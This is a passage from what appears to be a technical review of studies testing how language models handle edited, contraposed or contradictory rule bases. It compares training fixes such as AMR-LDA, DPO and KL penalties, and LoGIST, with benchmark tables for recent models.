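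Park and colleagues tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 500 problems from each dataset. They made two withdrawals from each problem, one that left the correct answer unchanged and one that changed it. Each time, they left the original theory in the conversation and told the model which sentence to disregard. The table gives the average accuracy of the ten models. "Candidate selection" is a simple task in which the model picks the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if none has priority.

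| Dataset and type of response | First answer (%) | After withdrawal, answer should stay (%) | After withdrawal, answer should change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate selection, answer only | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 |
| Candidate selection, brief reasoning | | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| FOLIO, answer only | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 |
| FOLIO, brief reasoning | | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter, answer only | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 |
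| ProofWriter, brief reasoning | | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The selection task gives the clearest result because every model's first answer was right. When a candidate lost priority but still had the highest score, the models chose someone else more than half the time. Some written explanations suggest that the model took the loss of priority as a reason to exclude the candidate and compared only the others.

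The ProofWriter figures are harder to interpret because the models got only about half of the original questions right, and Park and colleagues scored the second answer whether or not the first was correct. Some errors after a withdrawal therefore reflect difficulty with the original problem.

Asking the models to check what evidence remained helped little. In tests of five of the models on four datasets, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points on problems where the answer should stay the same.

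The averages also hide opposite tendencies. The next table shows answer-only results for three of the models.

| Model | ProofWriter, should stay (%) | ProofWriter, should change (%) | FOLIO, should stay (%) | FOLIO, should change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.0 | 15.4 | 35.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.0 | 68.8 | 31.6 | 99.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17.0 | 69.4 | 12.2 | 97.0 |

On ProofWriter, Qwen3-4B did badly when its answer should have changed, which agrees with Dhanda's result for the same model on a far larger sample. On FOLIO, it did badly when its answer should have stayed the same. The other two models had trouble keeping justified answers on both datasets. The problems as well as the model therefore affect whether it seems to hold on to old conclusions or abandon them too easily. A test that only removes essential support would miss cases where a model abandons a justified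 answer.

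## Training on edited rule bases

If a model fails on edited rule bases, the obvious remedy is to add edited problems to its training. This usually raises its score on the same kind of edit, as training on an operator mostly did in RobustLR. The score may rise because the model has learned what the operators mean, or only because it has learned how to answer that kind of problem. A RoBERTa model trained on edits containing "almost", for example, learned to ignore any sentence with such a word. Testing a model on kinds of edit absent from its training can distinguish the two explanations, but few researchers have done so.

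### Retraining on an attacker's edits

Gaskell and colleagues trained three models on RuleTaker and ran LAVA against them. They then added LAVA's edited problems, with labels from the solver, to the original data and resumed training.

| Model | Edited problems, before (%) | Edited problems, after (%) | Original problems, before (%) | Original problems, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 71.4 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
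| RoBERTa-Base | 69.9 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 98.6 |
| Distil-RoBERTa | 47.5 | 85.4 | 75.7 | 89.1 |

The scored problems may be the same ones the models had just trained on. The paper uses one symbol for both sets and mentions no held-out portion. The 71.4% also equals 100% minus LAVA's 28.6% success rate, so the scored problems are evidently the attacks on the old model. If Gaskell and colleagues did keep some attacks out of training, the 96.9% shows that the model can solve new problems edited by the same attacker in the same three ways. Otherwise, part of the gain could be memorization.

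They do not report training a new attacker against the retrained model in either case. LAVA had learned the old model's weaknesses, and the retrained model may have different ones. A new attacker would show whether retraining had removed the errors or only replaced them with different ones.

The model could also have made this gain without learning to follow proofs any better. Many of LAVA's replacement rules have a form that RuleTaker handles poorly, and retraining supplies many examples of it. This explanation is an inference made in this report.

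*LogicAttack* (Nakamura, Mashetty and colleagues, 2023) has a similar problem. It rewrote ordinary sentence pairs, in which the first sentence entails the second, using nine templates, including modus tollens and contraposition. It then added about 9,000 rewritten pairs to the training data of a RoBERTa-Large model. The share of attacks that fooled the model fell from 56.1% to 0.7%, while its accuracy on the original test stayed at 91.6%.

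The test used the same nine templates. Eight of them contain the word "if", and their correct answer is always "entailment". The ninth negates the second sentence and adds no "if". A model could solve nearly every attack by answering "entailment" whenever it sees "if". Invalid arguments in the same style would expose this shortcut, for example "If Charlie is tall, then Erin is kind. Erin is kind", followed by "Charlie is tall". The shortcut and the example are this report's own.

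### Equivalent and altered sentences in pairs

Other researchers train models on both edits that preserve meaning and edits that change it, so that the models must learn to tell them apart. In *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2021) made negative examples for exam questions by deleting, reversing or negating an if-then relation in the passage.

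Bao, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Meaning Representation-Based Logic-Driven Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning*, extended the idea with a system called AMR-LDA. It converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, edits the graph, and turns the result back into English. Four laws produce equivalent sentences: contraposition, double negation, swapping the parts of an "and", and rewriting "if p then q" as "not p or q". Adding or removing a "not" produces nonequivalent ones. The model then trains on the loss

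L = −Σ log [exp(h₊) / (exp(h₊) + exp(h₋))]

where h₊ scores the similarity between the original and an equivalent sentence, and h₋ the similarity between the original and a nonequivalent one. The loss falls as h₊ rises above h₋.

On two-step PARARULE Plus problems with one contraposed rule, a RoBERTa-Large trained this way scored 99.7%, compared with 74.0% for the same model trained with the 2021 augmentation method. But contraposition was one of AMR-LDA's four training laws, so the model had already trained on this kind of edit. The older method's templates had also garbled many contrapositives, for example turning "If the bald eagle is small, then the mouse is not small" into "If it is not small, then it will be not the bald eagle". In PARARULE Plus, a model can also sometimes infer the answer from the form of the question alone.

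AMR-LDA also makes mistakes. It rewrote the same sentence as "The bald eagle isn't small, unless the mouse is small". This means that the eagle isn't small if the mouse isn't small, but the correct contrapositive is that the eagle isn't small if the mouse is small (checked here). The training pair therefore had the wrong label.

Bao, Peng and colleagues also varied the number of laws in training. They could have left out one law and tested on it, but they measured only general tasks. On ReClor, a set of questions from graduate admissions exams, RoBERTa-Large scored between 59.8% and 61.8% with one to four laws, and adding laws did not steadily raise the score. In *LFC-DA*, Li (2025) searches systematically for equivalent formulas and adds invalid steps, such as reversing a rule, but likewise evaluates the trained model on general tasks.

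### A penalty for treating equivalent rules differently

*Conflict-Aware Fusion*, which reported that fine-tuned models failed when a rule was deleted or a contradiction was added, also proposes a four-stage remedy. The first two stages teach a model to check the premises before it reasons.

In the first stage, Bao and colleagues fine-tune the model on 11,200 examples of original and edited theories. Every model answer begins with a step that verifies the facts. The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a good and a bad response. For a contradictory theory x, the good response y⁺ notes the contradiction and stops, while the bad response y⁻ declares the premises consistent and continues. The loss is

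L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under a frozen earlier copy, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant (0.1 in this experiment). The loss falls as the model favors the good response more strongly than the frozen copy does.

After these stages, Qwen2-1.5B scored 1.000 on unedited theories but 0.327 on De Morgan rewrites, which turn "not (p and q)" into "not p or not q" and "not (p or q)" into "not p and not q". After ordinary fine-tuning on unedited theories, the same model had scored 1.000 on these rewrites, though it might have done so by always answering True. Training on edits that change the answer apparently led the model to treat equivalent rewrites as if they changed the answer too.

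The third stage adds a penalty for this. Let x be a theory, x̃ an equivalent rewrite and y the correct written solution, with T tokens (words or parts of words). At each token t, the model has one probability distribution over the next token given x, Pₜ, and another given x̃, Qₜ. The new loss is

L = L_CE + (λ/2T) Σₜ [KL(Pₜ‖Qₜ) + KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)]

L_CE is the usual loss for predicting the correct solution from x. KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q) measures how far two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. Suppose the model gives True a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.1 on the rewrite. The average of the two KL terms at that token is then about 1.76. It is 0 if the probability is 0.9 on both or 0.1 on both (own calculation), so the penalty favours agreement whether or not the answer is right.

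It raised accuracy on rewrites from 0.741 to 0.999, as intended. But sensitivity to real changes fell from 1.0 to 0.47, which matches the average of the scores for essential deletions and contradictions in the next table.

| Model and stage | Unedited | Essential rule deleted | Contradiction added | Two to five rewrites combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, first two stages | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.635 |
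| With penalty | 0.812 | 0.590 | 0.344 | 0.993 |
| With solver reward | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3-8B, first stage only | 0.333 | 0.460 | 0.656 | 0.006 |
| With penalty | 0.549 | 0.503 | 0.344 | 1.000 |
| With solver reward | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

### Why invariance and sensitivity pull apart

A perfect reasoner has no difficulty being both invariant and sensitive, since the two abilities concern different edits. A model has difficulty if it can't yet tell those edits apart. Take the rule "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall" and two changes to it:

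- "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall" preserves the meaning.
- "Erin is not kind, if Charlie is tall" reverses the conclusion.

Both edits add "not" to a familiar rule, so a model that learns to ignore the added words will do better on the first and worse on the second. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern with images.

Bao and colleagues say the penalty suppresses every change in the model's output, including the necessary ones. But the formula compares only equivalent versions, so it does not directly penalize a different answer after a deletion. The model may instead have lost what it had learned earlier, because the third stage starts from unedited theories and their rewrites and gives no practice with edits that change a theory's meaning. The fall from 1.000 to 0.812 on unedited theories supports this explanation, since suppressing changes in output would not by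 itself have lowered the score on the original problems (inferred here).

### A reward from a solver

The fourth stage replaces the comparison between outputs with a check of the answer. The model writes a solution, a program extracts its final True or False, and a solver supplies the correct answer. The reward r is 1 if they match and −1 otherwise, or if the program finds no answer. Training uses REINFORCE, the method that also trained LAVA's attacker to favor edits with above-average results. It minimizes

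L = −E[(r − b) log π(τ|x)]

where τ is the written solution and b a running average of past rewards. Half of each batch consists of unedited theories, and the other half mixes deletions, contradictions and rewrites. One reward can teach both abilities because the solver's answer stays the same after a rewrite and changes after a real edit.

The reward restored both abilities only in the 8-billion-parameter model. In the smaller one, accuracy on combined rewrites fell from 0.993 to 0.773, and most of the errors were on theories that combined at least three laws. Bao and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's limited capacity.

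They say that their solver uses forward chaining, but plain forward chaining can't derive the original conclusions from contraposed rules. Using the fact "Anne is green or blue" also requires considering each case separately, which plain forward chaining doesn't do. The labels for rewrites must therefore come from the original theory or from a stronger solver (inferred here). Otherwise the reward would penalize correct answers.

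### One template for training and testing

Bao and colleagues used 80 of their 100 base theories for training and 20 for testing. All 100 share one structure, so the held-out theories do not test the model on a new structure. The reward stage also trains on every kind of edit in the test. A score of 1.000 therefore shows that the model learned to handle these edits to theories with this structure.

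Simple cues may be enough for that. The printed base theory has one fact, and the contradictory version adds a second fact containing "not". A model could answer False whenever it sees the extra fact, without checking for a contradiction. Adding a fact that creates no contradiction, such as "Anne is not tall", would test this. Similarly, the generator always deletes a designated key rule from the main chain, so the model might learn to look for a gap in one place. Both cues are inferred from the published examples and algorithm.

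Bao and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on two datasets absent from its training. After all four training stages, it scored 98.2% on LogicNLI and 89.4% on MNLI, compared with 58.5% and 34.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. But these figures cover only problems that contain contradictions, and the model had just been trained to look for them. A model that always reported a contradiction would score 100%. The results are weak evidence of transfer without the rate of false alarms on consistent problems.

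The paper also compares its method with simply mixing edited problems into training, without the verification step. Trained this way, Qwen2 scored 0.525 on unedited theories and 0.405 after essential deletions. On contradictions, what appears to be the same model scored 0.972 in the main comparison and 0.000 in an appendix, so it is unclear how much adding edited problems without verification helps with contradictions.

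### LoGIST and canonical decision diagrams

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, instead give a language model an extra input that is the same for all equivalent versions of a theory. Their system, LoGIST, computes this input from a decision diagram, a chart of yes/no tests that ends in 1 (true) or 0 (false).

Their example is the formula (x₁ or x₂) and x₃. The tests always come in the order x₁, x₂, x₃:

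1. Test x₁. If it is true, go to x₃. If not, go to x₂.
2. Test x₂. If it is true, go to x₃. If not, the result is 0.
3. Test x₃. If it is true, the result is 1. If not, it is 0.

The diagram needs three tests instead of a full tree's seven because the procedure merges identical parts and removes any test whose outcome makes no difference. For instance, x₂ doesn't matter if x₁ is true. If the tests follow a fixed order, every equivalent formula produces the same diagram, so "(x₁ and x₃) or (x₂ and x₃)" gives the same three tests. Changing the original "or" to "and" gives a different diagram, in which the result is 0 as soon as x₁ is false.

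For a rule base, each variable is a basic sentence such as "Erin is kind", and the formula joins all the facts and rules with "and". The diagram therefore ends in 1 for exactly those situations in which they all hold. The logic is classical, so a rule and its contrapositive have the same diagram.

A small network turns the diagram into a vector, or embedding, by passing information along its branches from the first test to the two results. Liu and colleagues first train this network to give similar vectors to diagrams with the same structure and different vectors to others. A second network maps the result into the language model's own vector space. At selected layers, the language model then updates its internal vectors H:

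H′ = H + tanh(α) W Attn(H, g)

Here g is the diagram's embedding, W is a learned matrix, and α is a learned number that controls the strength of the update. Attention normally lets each word draw on different parts of an input, but this formula has only one embedding, so every word in a layer receives the same update (this follows from the formula but is not in the paper).

### PPO, GRPO and LoGIST's results

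Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, on 1,500 problems with plain if-then rules. They compared versions with and without LoGIST under three training methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce worked solutions.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the model write its own solutions and rewards correct final answers. A second network estimates the expected reward, and solutions that do better than expected become more likely. PPO limits how far each update can move the model.
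- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no second network. It samples several solutions to the same problem, here five, and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of five are correct and rewards are 1 or 0, the average is 0.4, so the correct solutions become more likely and the others less.

The test contained 900 new problems and versions of each rewritten using De Morgan's laws, double negation and the replacement of "if p then q" by "not p or q". None of these forms appeared in training. Inconsistency here is the share of problems whose predicted label changed after the rewrite. The table gives the results for a mixture of the rewrites.

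| Training | Inconsistency (%) | Inconsistency with LoGIST (%) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with LoGIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.0 | 15.8 | 63.5 | 65.1 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.9 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| GRPO | 37.1 | 16.6 | 62.7 | 66.8 |

Under PPO and GRPO, inconsistency fell by more than half while accuracy rose by only two to four points, so part of the added consistency consists of repeated mistakes. Under PPO, the model gave the same wrong answer to both versions of at most 18% of the problems without LoGIST and at least 22% with it. Under GRPO, the share was at most 15% without LoGIST and at least 17% with it. The share of problems the model got right both times probably rose as well, from 51–62% to 61–64% under PPO. These limits and ranges were calculated for this report from the published inconsistency and accuracy on the original problems, assuming both come from the same runs.

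LoGIST also gets help that the plain model does not. Its procedure orders the variables starting from the statement being tested. In one printed diagram, the first test is whether Aurora contributes to film preservation, and the "no" branch leads directly to 0, meaning that no situation consistent with the theory makes this statement false, so it must be true. If the statement's variable always comes first, as the ordering implies, the answer can be read from the first test, though this is an inference made in this report.

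The language models made little use of the diagram. When Liu and colleagues put all of it into the prompt as text, the SFT model scored 67.4% on the original problems, down from 68.3% without it, and its inconsistency on the mixed rewrites rose from 19.0% to 21.3%. The learned embedding worked better than the text, but the best Llama result with it was 73.0% on the original problems, whereas a solver with the same formulas would get every answer right.

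The main experiments built the diagrams from the exact formulas behind the English. In a more realistic test, an untrained copy of Llama translated the English into formulas. On the mixed rewrites, 73.6% of its translations had the correct structure. Even with these imperfect translations, the GRPO version scored 65.6% on the mixed rewrites, compared with 66.8% with exact formulas and 62.7% for the plain model.

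### Kinds of edit absent from training

| Training method | Edits in training | Results on kinds of edit absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| LAVA retraining | Deletions, replaced facts, negated statements | None |
| LogicAttack | Nine templates | None |
| AMR-LDA | Four equivalence laws and changes to "not" | None |
| Bao and colleagues, first two stages | Deletions and contradictions | 0.327 on De Morgan rewrites, if the first stage contained none |
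| Bao and colleagues, all four stages | All the kinds of edit in the main test | None |
| LoGIST | None | Two to four points more accurate on mixed rewrites |

LoGIST has the best evidence of improvement on unfamiliar edits, but its diagram removes the difference between the original and the rewrite before the input reaches the embedding network. The language model still has to read the unfamiliar English, and its accuracy drops. Under PPO without LoGIST, it scored 9.2 points lower on the mixed rewrites than on the originals, and adding LoGIST reduced that gap to 6.6 points. Under GRPO, LoGIST reduced the gap only from 7.5 to 6.2 points (own calculations).

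All of LoGIST's rewrites preserve the answer too. None of these studies trains a model on some edits and then tests it on a new kind that changes the answer, such as an extra condition joined by "and". High consistency doesn't require training on a particular suite of edits, since o4-mini was consistent on 96.9% of Gu and Chen's families without fine-tuning on them. But OpenAI has not published the model's training data, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of rewrite it included.

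Researchers can control this with a small model and a generator. They could train the model on deletions, contrapositives and negated conclusions, hold out De Morgan rewrites and added "and" and "or" conditions for testing, and use a solver to label every example. A model that learned only the edits should improve only on the kinds it was trained on, while one that learned the logical operators should also improve on the held-out kinds, including edits that change the answer.

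## General-purpose language models under the same edits

RoBERTa and T5, fine-tuned on unedited rule bases, failed on edited ones. A general-purpose model learns from much broader text and gets the problem in a prompt. In 2022, GPT-3 averaged only 0.36 on RobustLR's contrast sets. Models from 2025 and 2026 do far better, and the strongest solve nearly all short problems with a contraposed rule. On longer or more awkwardly worded problems, they still change many answers even when the logic stays the same.

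The newest model in these tests is GPT-5.4, from early 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may score higher.

### Contrapositives and double negation

Gu and Chen ran their benchmark, CRTBench, in April 2026. It has 50 question families in each of seven categories, and the published examples need only one or two steps of reasoning. In the table, "all versions" is the family consistency score. Each of the last three columns gives the share of families in which the model got both the base question and one particular rewrite right.

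| Model | Released | Base question (%) | All versions (%) | Contrapositive (%) | Double negation (%) | Passive voice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 2026 | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 2026 | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 2026 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 2026 | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
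| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

One contraposed problem has the premises "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" and "It is raining." The model needs modus tollens to conclude that the ground is wet. o4-mini solved nearly all problems like this one, while RoBERTa-Large and T5-Large solved only about a fifth of contraposed problems with a definite answer, according to estimates from RobustLR. The comparison is loose because RobustLR contraposes every rule in a longer theory.

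GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was weakest on contrapositives. High reasoning effort raised its score on them by 22 points. Prompting it to think step by step raised its overall consistency only from 60.3% to 61.7%.

Some of the items labelled as contrapositives are not contrapositives. In the nested-negation category, the base question asks whether cats are mammals, and the "contrapositive" asks, "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" The base question contains no rule that could have a contrapositive, and the answer depends on general knowledge. If all 50 families in that category contain an item like this, GPT-5.4-mini's score on the remaining 240 contrapositives could be anywhere from 67% to 88% (own calculation), which is still a clear weakness, though its size is uncertain.

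### GPT-5.4 on "all" and "some"

High reasoning effort left GPT-5.4's overall consistency at 86.6% because a drop from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some" cancelled the gains in other categories. Excluding those questions, consistency rose from 85.7% to 97.7%.

The 119 wrong "Cannot be determined" answers lowered the model's accuracy on single questions from 98.0% to 52.4%. The model gave this answer to 24 of the 50 base questions, 38 of the double negations, 26 of the reversed questions, 26 of the rewrites that swap "all" and "some", and only 5 of the contrapositives (own calculation). Since it failed the base question so often, the rewriting was not the main problem.

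Gu and Chen describe this as overcautious hedging, but a difference in logical convention could also be responsible. In first-order logic, "All dragons have wings" is true if there are no dragons, so "Some dragons have wings" does not follow from it. If CRTBench includes inferences from "all" to "some", a model applying that convention would have good reason to answer "Cannot be determined". The paper prints no question from this category, so this explanation is only a possibility.

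### Rewriting every rule in a longer proof

Before building LoGIST, Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, all released in 2025. The test problems chain several rules together. In the mixed version, a program rewrites the rule at each step, using the same logical laws as in the later tests of LoGIST. These laws do not include contraposition.

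After rewriting, the models changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by as much as 20 percentage points. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so Liu and colleagues ran the original problems repeatedly to measure this. For all three models, the share of changed answers was about 20 points higher after rewriting than on repetition. Qwen3-Next-80B changed only 2.6% of its answers on repetition. If the difference was close to 20 points for every model, the least stable one must have changed about 17% on repetition (own calculation). Without the repeated runs, all of its changed answers would have seemed to result from the rewriting.

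The noise estimate comes from the original problems, though. Models' results may vary more from run to run on the rewritten problems, which are harder for them, so some of the 20 points could still be noise.

Liu and colleagues added each law to the prompt, with its formula and an explanation of when to use it, but this barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy on the mixed problems rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, while Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

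They conclude that the models fail to recognize logical equivalence, and they argue that greater difficulty is not the main cause. As evidence, they compare two rewritten versions of the same problems, one with a mix of rewrites and one that only replaces "if p then q" with "not p or q". Between these versions, o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% of the problems and from wrong to right on 10.8%. If one version were harder, most changes should go in one direction.

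This argument is weaker for the comparison with the original problems. A 20-point fall in accuracy means that changes from right to wrong outnumbered the reverse by 20 in every 100 problems. Changes between two rewritten versions could also be nearly equal in both directions if the model misread different awkward sentences in each version.

Some of the sentences are awkward enough for this. A rewritten rule in the style of their printed example would be "It is not the case that Charlie is tall or round, or Erin is kind". The intended meaning is that either Charlie is neither tall nor round, or Erin is kind. The sentence could also mean that none of the three things is true. If a fact states that Charlie is tall, a careful reader can reject this second meaning because it contradicts the fact. A model that adopts it anyway has misread the English, and its error doesn't show that it fails to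 grasp the equivalence. (The ambiguity was noticed here, and its effect on the scores is unknown.)

### Edits that change a rule but keep the answer

Thatikonda and colleagues edit operators in a way that falls between a contrast set and an equivalence set. Suppose a theory states that Charlie is tall, that Charlie is round, and that Erin is kind if Charlie is tall *or* round. Changing "or" to "and" gives the rule a different meaning, but Erin is still kind because Charlie is both. Without the fact that Charlie is round, the same edit would make the answer Unknown. (The example was devised here.)

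Their program edits the logical form of a problem. It can change "or" to "and", switch between inclusive and exclusive "or", or delete a "not". In problems about the order of objects, it can swap "less than" and "greater than". A solver keeps only the edits that leave the final answer unchanged, and Gemini 2.5 Flash revises the English to match. Three human judges accepted 89 of 90 sampled revisions by majority vote.

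A model that overlooks such an edit still gives the right answer, so an unchanged answer isn't evidence that it understood the new rule, but a change from right to wrong is an error.

The edits hardly changed average accuracy, partly because of how Thatikonda and colleagues calculate it. If a problem has no second edit, they reuse the model's answer to the unedited version. Only 26 of the 117 FOLIO problems had a second edit, so the other 91 could not affect the change in accuracy. Gemma3-27B's answers changed from wrong to right on four of the 26 problems and from right to wrong on three, so it got one more problem right after two edits than before (own calculation from the published percentages).

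The next table gives flip rates, where a flip is a change in whether the answer is correct. All three models are from 2025 and wrote out their reasoning. Logical Deduction problems involve working out the order of a set of objects, and AR-LSAT contains analytical puzzles from law school admission tests.

| Dataset | Edits | Edited problems | Gemma3-27B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
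| FOLIO | 1 | 68 | 16.2 | 10.3 | 11.8 |
| FOLIO | 2 | 26 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| Logical Deduction | 1 | 124 | 9.7 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Logical Deduction | 2 | 107 | 12.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| AR-LSAT | 1 | 98 | 21.4 | 18.4 | 11.2 |
| AR-LSAT | 3 | 26 | 23.1 | 11.5 | 23.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost perfectly stable on Logical Deduction but not on the other two datasets. Many of the samples are small, and of the eight flip rates published for this model, only the 23.1% on AR-LSAT was significantly above 5%, the level that Thatikonda and colleagues treat as meaningful.

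### When the same edits change the answer

In a separate test, Thatikonda and colleagues made one operator edit at a time and compared edits that keep the answer with edits that change it. For four open models from 2024 and 2025, the table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points and how often each model still gave the original answer after the correct answer had changed.

| Model | FOLIO, same answer | FOLIO, new answer | FOLIO, original answer given (%) | Logical Deduction, new answer | Logical Deduction, original answer given (%) |
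|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | 27.5 | −13.0 | 13.1 |
| Llama3-8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | 42.0 | −8.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | 15.9 | −0.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.5 | −4.7 | 23.2 | −8.2 | 18.9 |

On FOLIO, three of the four models lost over 20 points when the edit changed the answer but almost none when the answer stayed the same. The original problems may have been in the models' training data, since FOLIO has been public since 2022. The models may also have failed to account for the edit, or the new problems may have been harder. Thatikonda and colleagues acknowledge that a new answer often requires substantially different reasoning.

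How often a model gives the original answer helps separate these explanations, but the rate needs a baseline. FOLIO has three labels, so a model that erred at random on the changed problems would give the original answer in half of its errors. Accuracy on the whole dataset suggests roughly that Gemma3-27B got about 42% of the changed problems wrong and Qwen3-4B about 35%. The original answer would then account for about two thirds of Gemma's errors and just under half of Qwen's (own calculation), so only Gemma's errors suggest a bias toward the original answer. Unlike the small models in Dhanda's conversations, these models did not see the original problem or their first answer alongside the edited problem, so any such bias must come from training or from the unchanged parts of the problem.

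### GPT-4o and contradictory premises

Bao and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced, 800 questions about theories with an added contradiction. It answered 56.0% correctly, compared with 78.9% on the original theories and 81.8% on theories with an essential rule deleted. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from 2025, scored 43.9% on the theories with an added contradiction.

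Bao and colleagues describe a failure in which the premises state A, "not B" and "if A then B". GPT-4o often identified the conflict but then still concluded B from A and the rule. They interpret this as the model checking the premises but not acting on the result. But GPT-4o had evidently detected the contradiction, and its error was to depart from the benchmark's convention that every statement is False when the premises conflict.

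The 56.0% doesn't measure how often GPT-4o overlooked a contradiction, either. In the sample that Bao and colleagues translated into Lean, 30 of the 42 questions about contradictory theories already had the answer False before this convention applied. A model could get those right by ordinary deduction without noticing any conflict. (This mix of labels differs from their printed example, in which every original answer is True.)

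### Larger rule bases without reasoning

An October 2026 experiment in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) shows how the size of a rule base affects stability. Jiang and Zhai wrote theories about made-up words in two versions, one with rules of the form "If a and b, then c" and the other with "c holds whenever a and b hold", and kept the rules in the same order. Forward chaining supplied the correct answer, which was yes for half the problems. When the answer was no, the theory still had a rule that concluded the statement, but one link in the derivation was missing, so matching the statement to a rule's conclusion wasn't enough to answer correctly.

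The table gives results for two OpenAI models from 2025, with 200 pairs for each size. GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning effort and used no reasoning tokens, and GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning mode.

| Model | Rules | Both right (%) | Both wrong (%) | Exactly one right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 79.5 | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| | 32 | 37.0 | 30.5 | 32.5 |
| | 128 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 90.0 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
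| | 32 | 36.0 | 32.5 | 31.5 |
| | 128 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 12.0 |

A model's average accuracy is the share of pairs with both answers right plus half the share with exactly one right. For GPT-5, this falls from about 86% with four rules to 53% with 32 and 46% with 128 (own calculation). Guessing would give 50%, so at the larger sizes GPT-5 was no longer solving the problems in either wording, and its changes of answer are weak evidence about whether it recognized the two wordings as equivalent. It could usually solve the problems with four rules, so the 12.5% figure is more informative, though it includes some noise because Jiang and Zhai sampled the answers at random and did not repeat identical prompts in this experiment.

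GPT-4.1 had the opposite problem. With 128 rules, it gave matching answers to 88% of the pairs but was right only half the time. It could have reached that agreement rate by giving the same answer to most questions, regardless of the rules.

Such a bias is common in related tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". Most leaned toward one answer, Yes or No, regardless of the logic. Accuracy also differed by up to 64 points between questions that meant the same thing but worded the negation differently, such as asking if a conclusion is "incorrect" or "not correct".

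Reasoning makes a large difference on a simpler task. Jiang and Zhai also described people standing in a line, rewrote sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" as "Bob is behind Amy", and asked the model to judge the order of the two people at the ends. With 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4's answers to the original and rewritten descriptions matched in 79.2% of cases without reasoning, 96.0% at low reasoning effort and 99.4% at high effort. With 2,048 people, agreement at high effort dropped to 67.0%, but that test also changed which sentences were rewritten, so length may not be the only cause.

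### Why the results disagree

A model can look reliable in one test and unreliable in another. On CRTBench, o4-mini got every version right in 96.9% of families. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026) found that o4-mini changed its answer on 22.1% of 3,091 pairs of logically equivalent problems. They used 20 kinds of rewrite, including applying De Morgan's laws, changing names and reordering premises. The rates for the other five models ranged from 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet (2025) to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, with GPT-5.2 (2025) at 26.8%.

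Some of the difference arises because these problems are harder. Most come from FOLIO, and o4-mini answered only 69.4% of the originals correctly, compared with 98.6% on CRTBench. A model is more likely to change an answer it gave with low confidence. But after the edits, o4-mini also gave wrong answers to about 19% of the problems it had originally answered correctly (own calculation), so difficulty doesn't explain the whole difference.

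The wording probably contributes too. A language model writes the English for each rewritten formula, and in one printed example "southeast of Baku" becomes "bears relation SoutheastOf to baku". *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same method, reports that an audit found few false alarms. Such an audit can confirm that a sentence has the right meaning, but the sentence may still be harder to read than the original. New names produced one of the highest rates of change, 33.1%. Because many FOLIO problems concern real places and people, renaming may also prevent the model from using general knowledge that had helped it (an inference made here).

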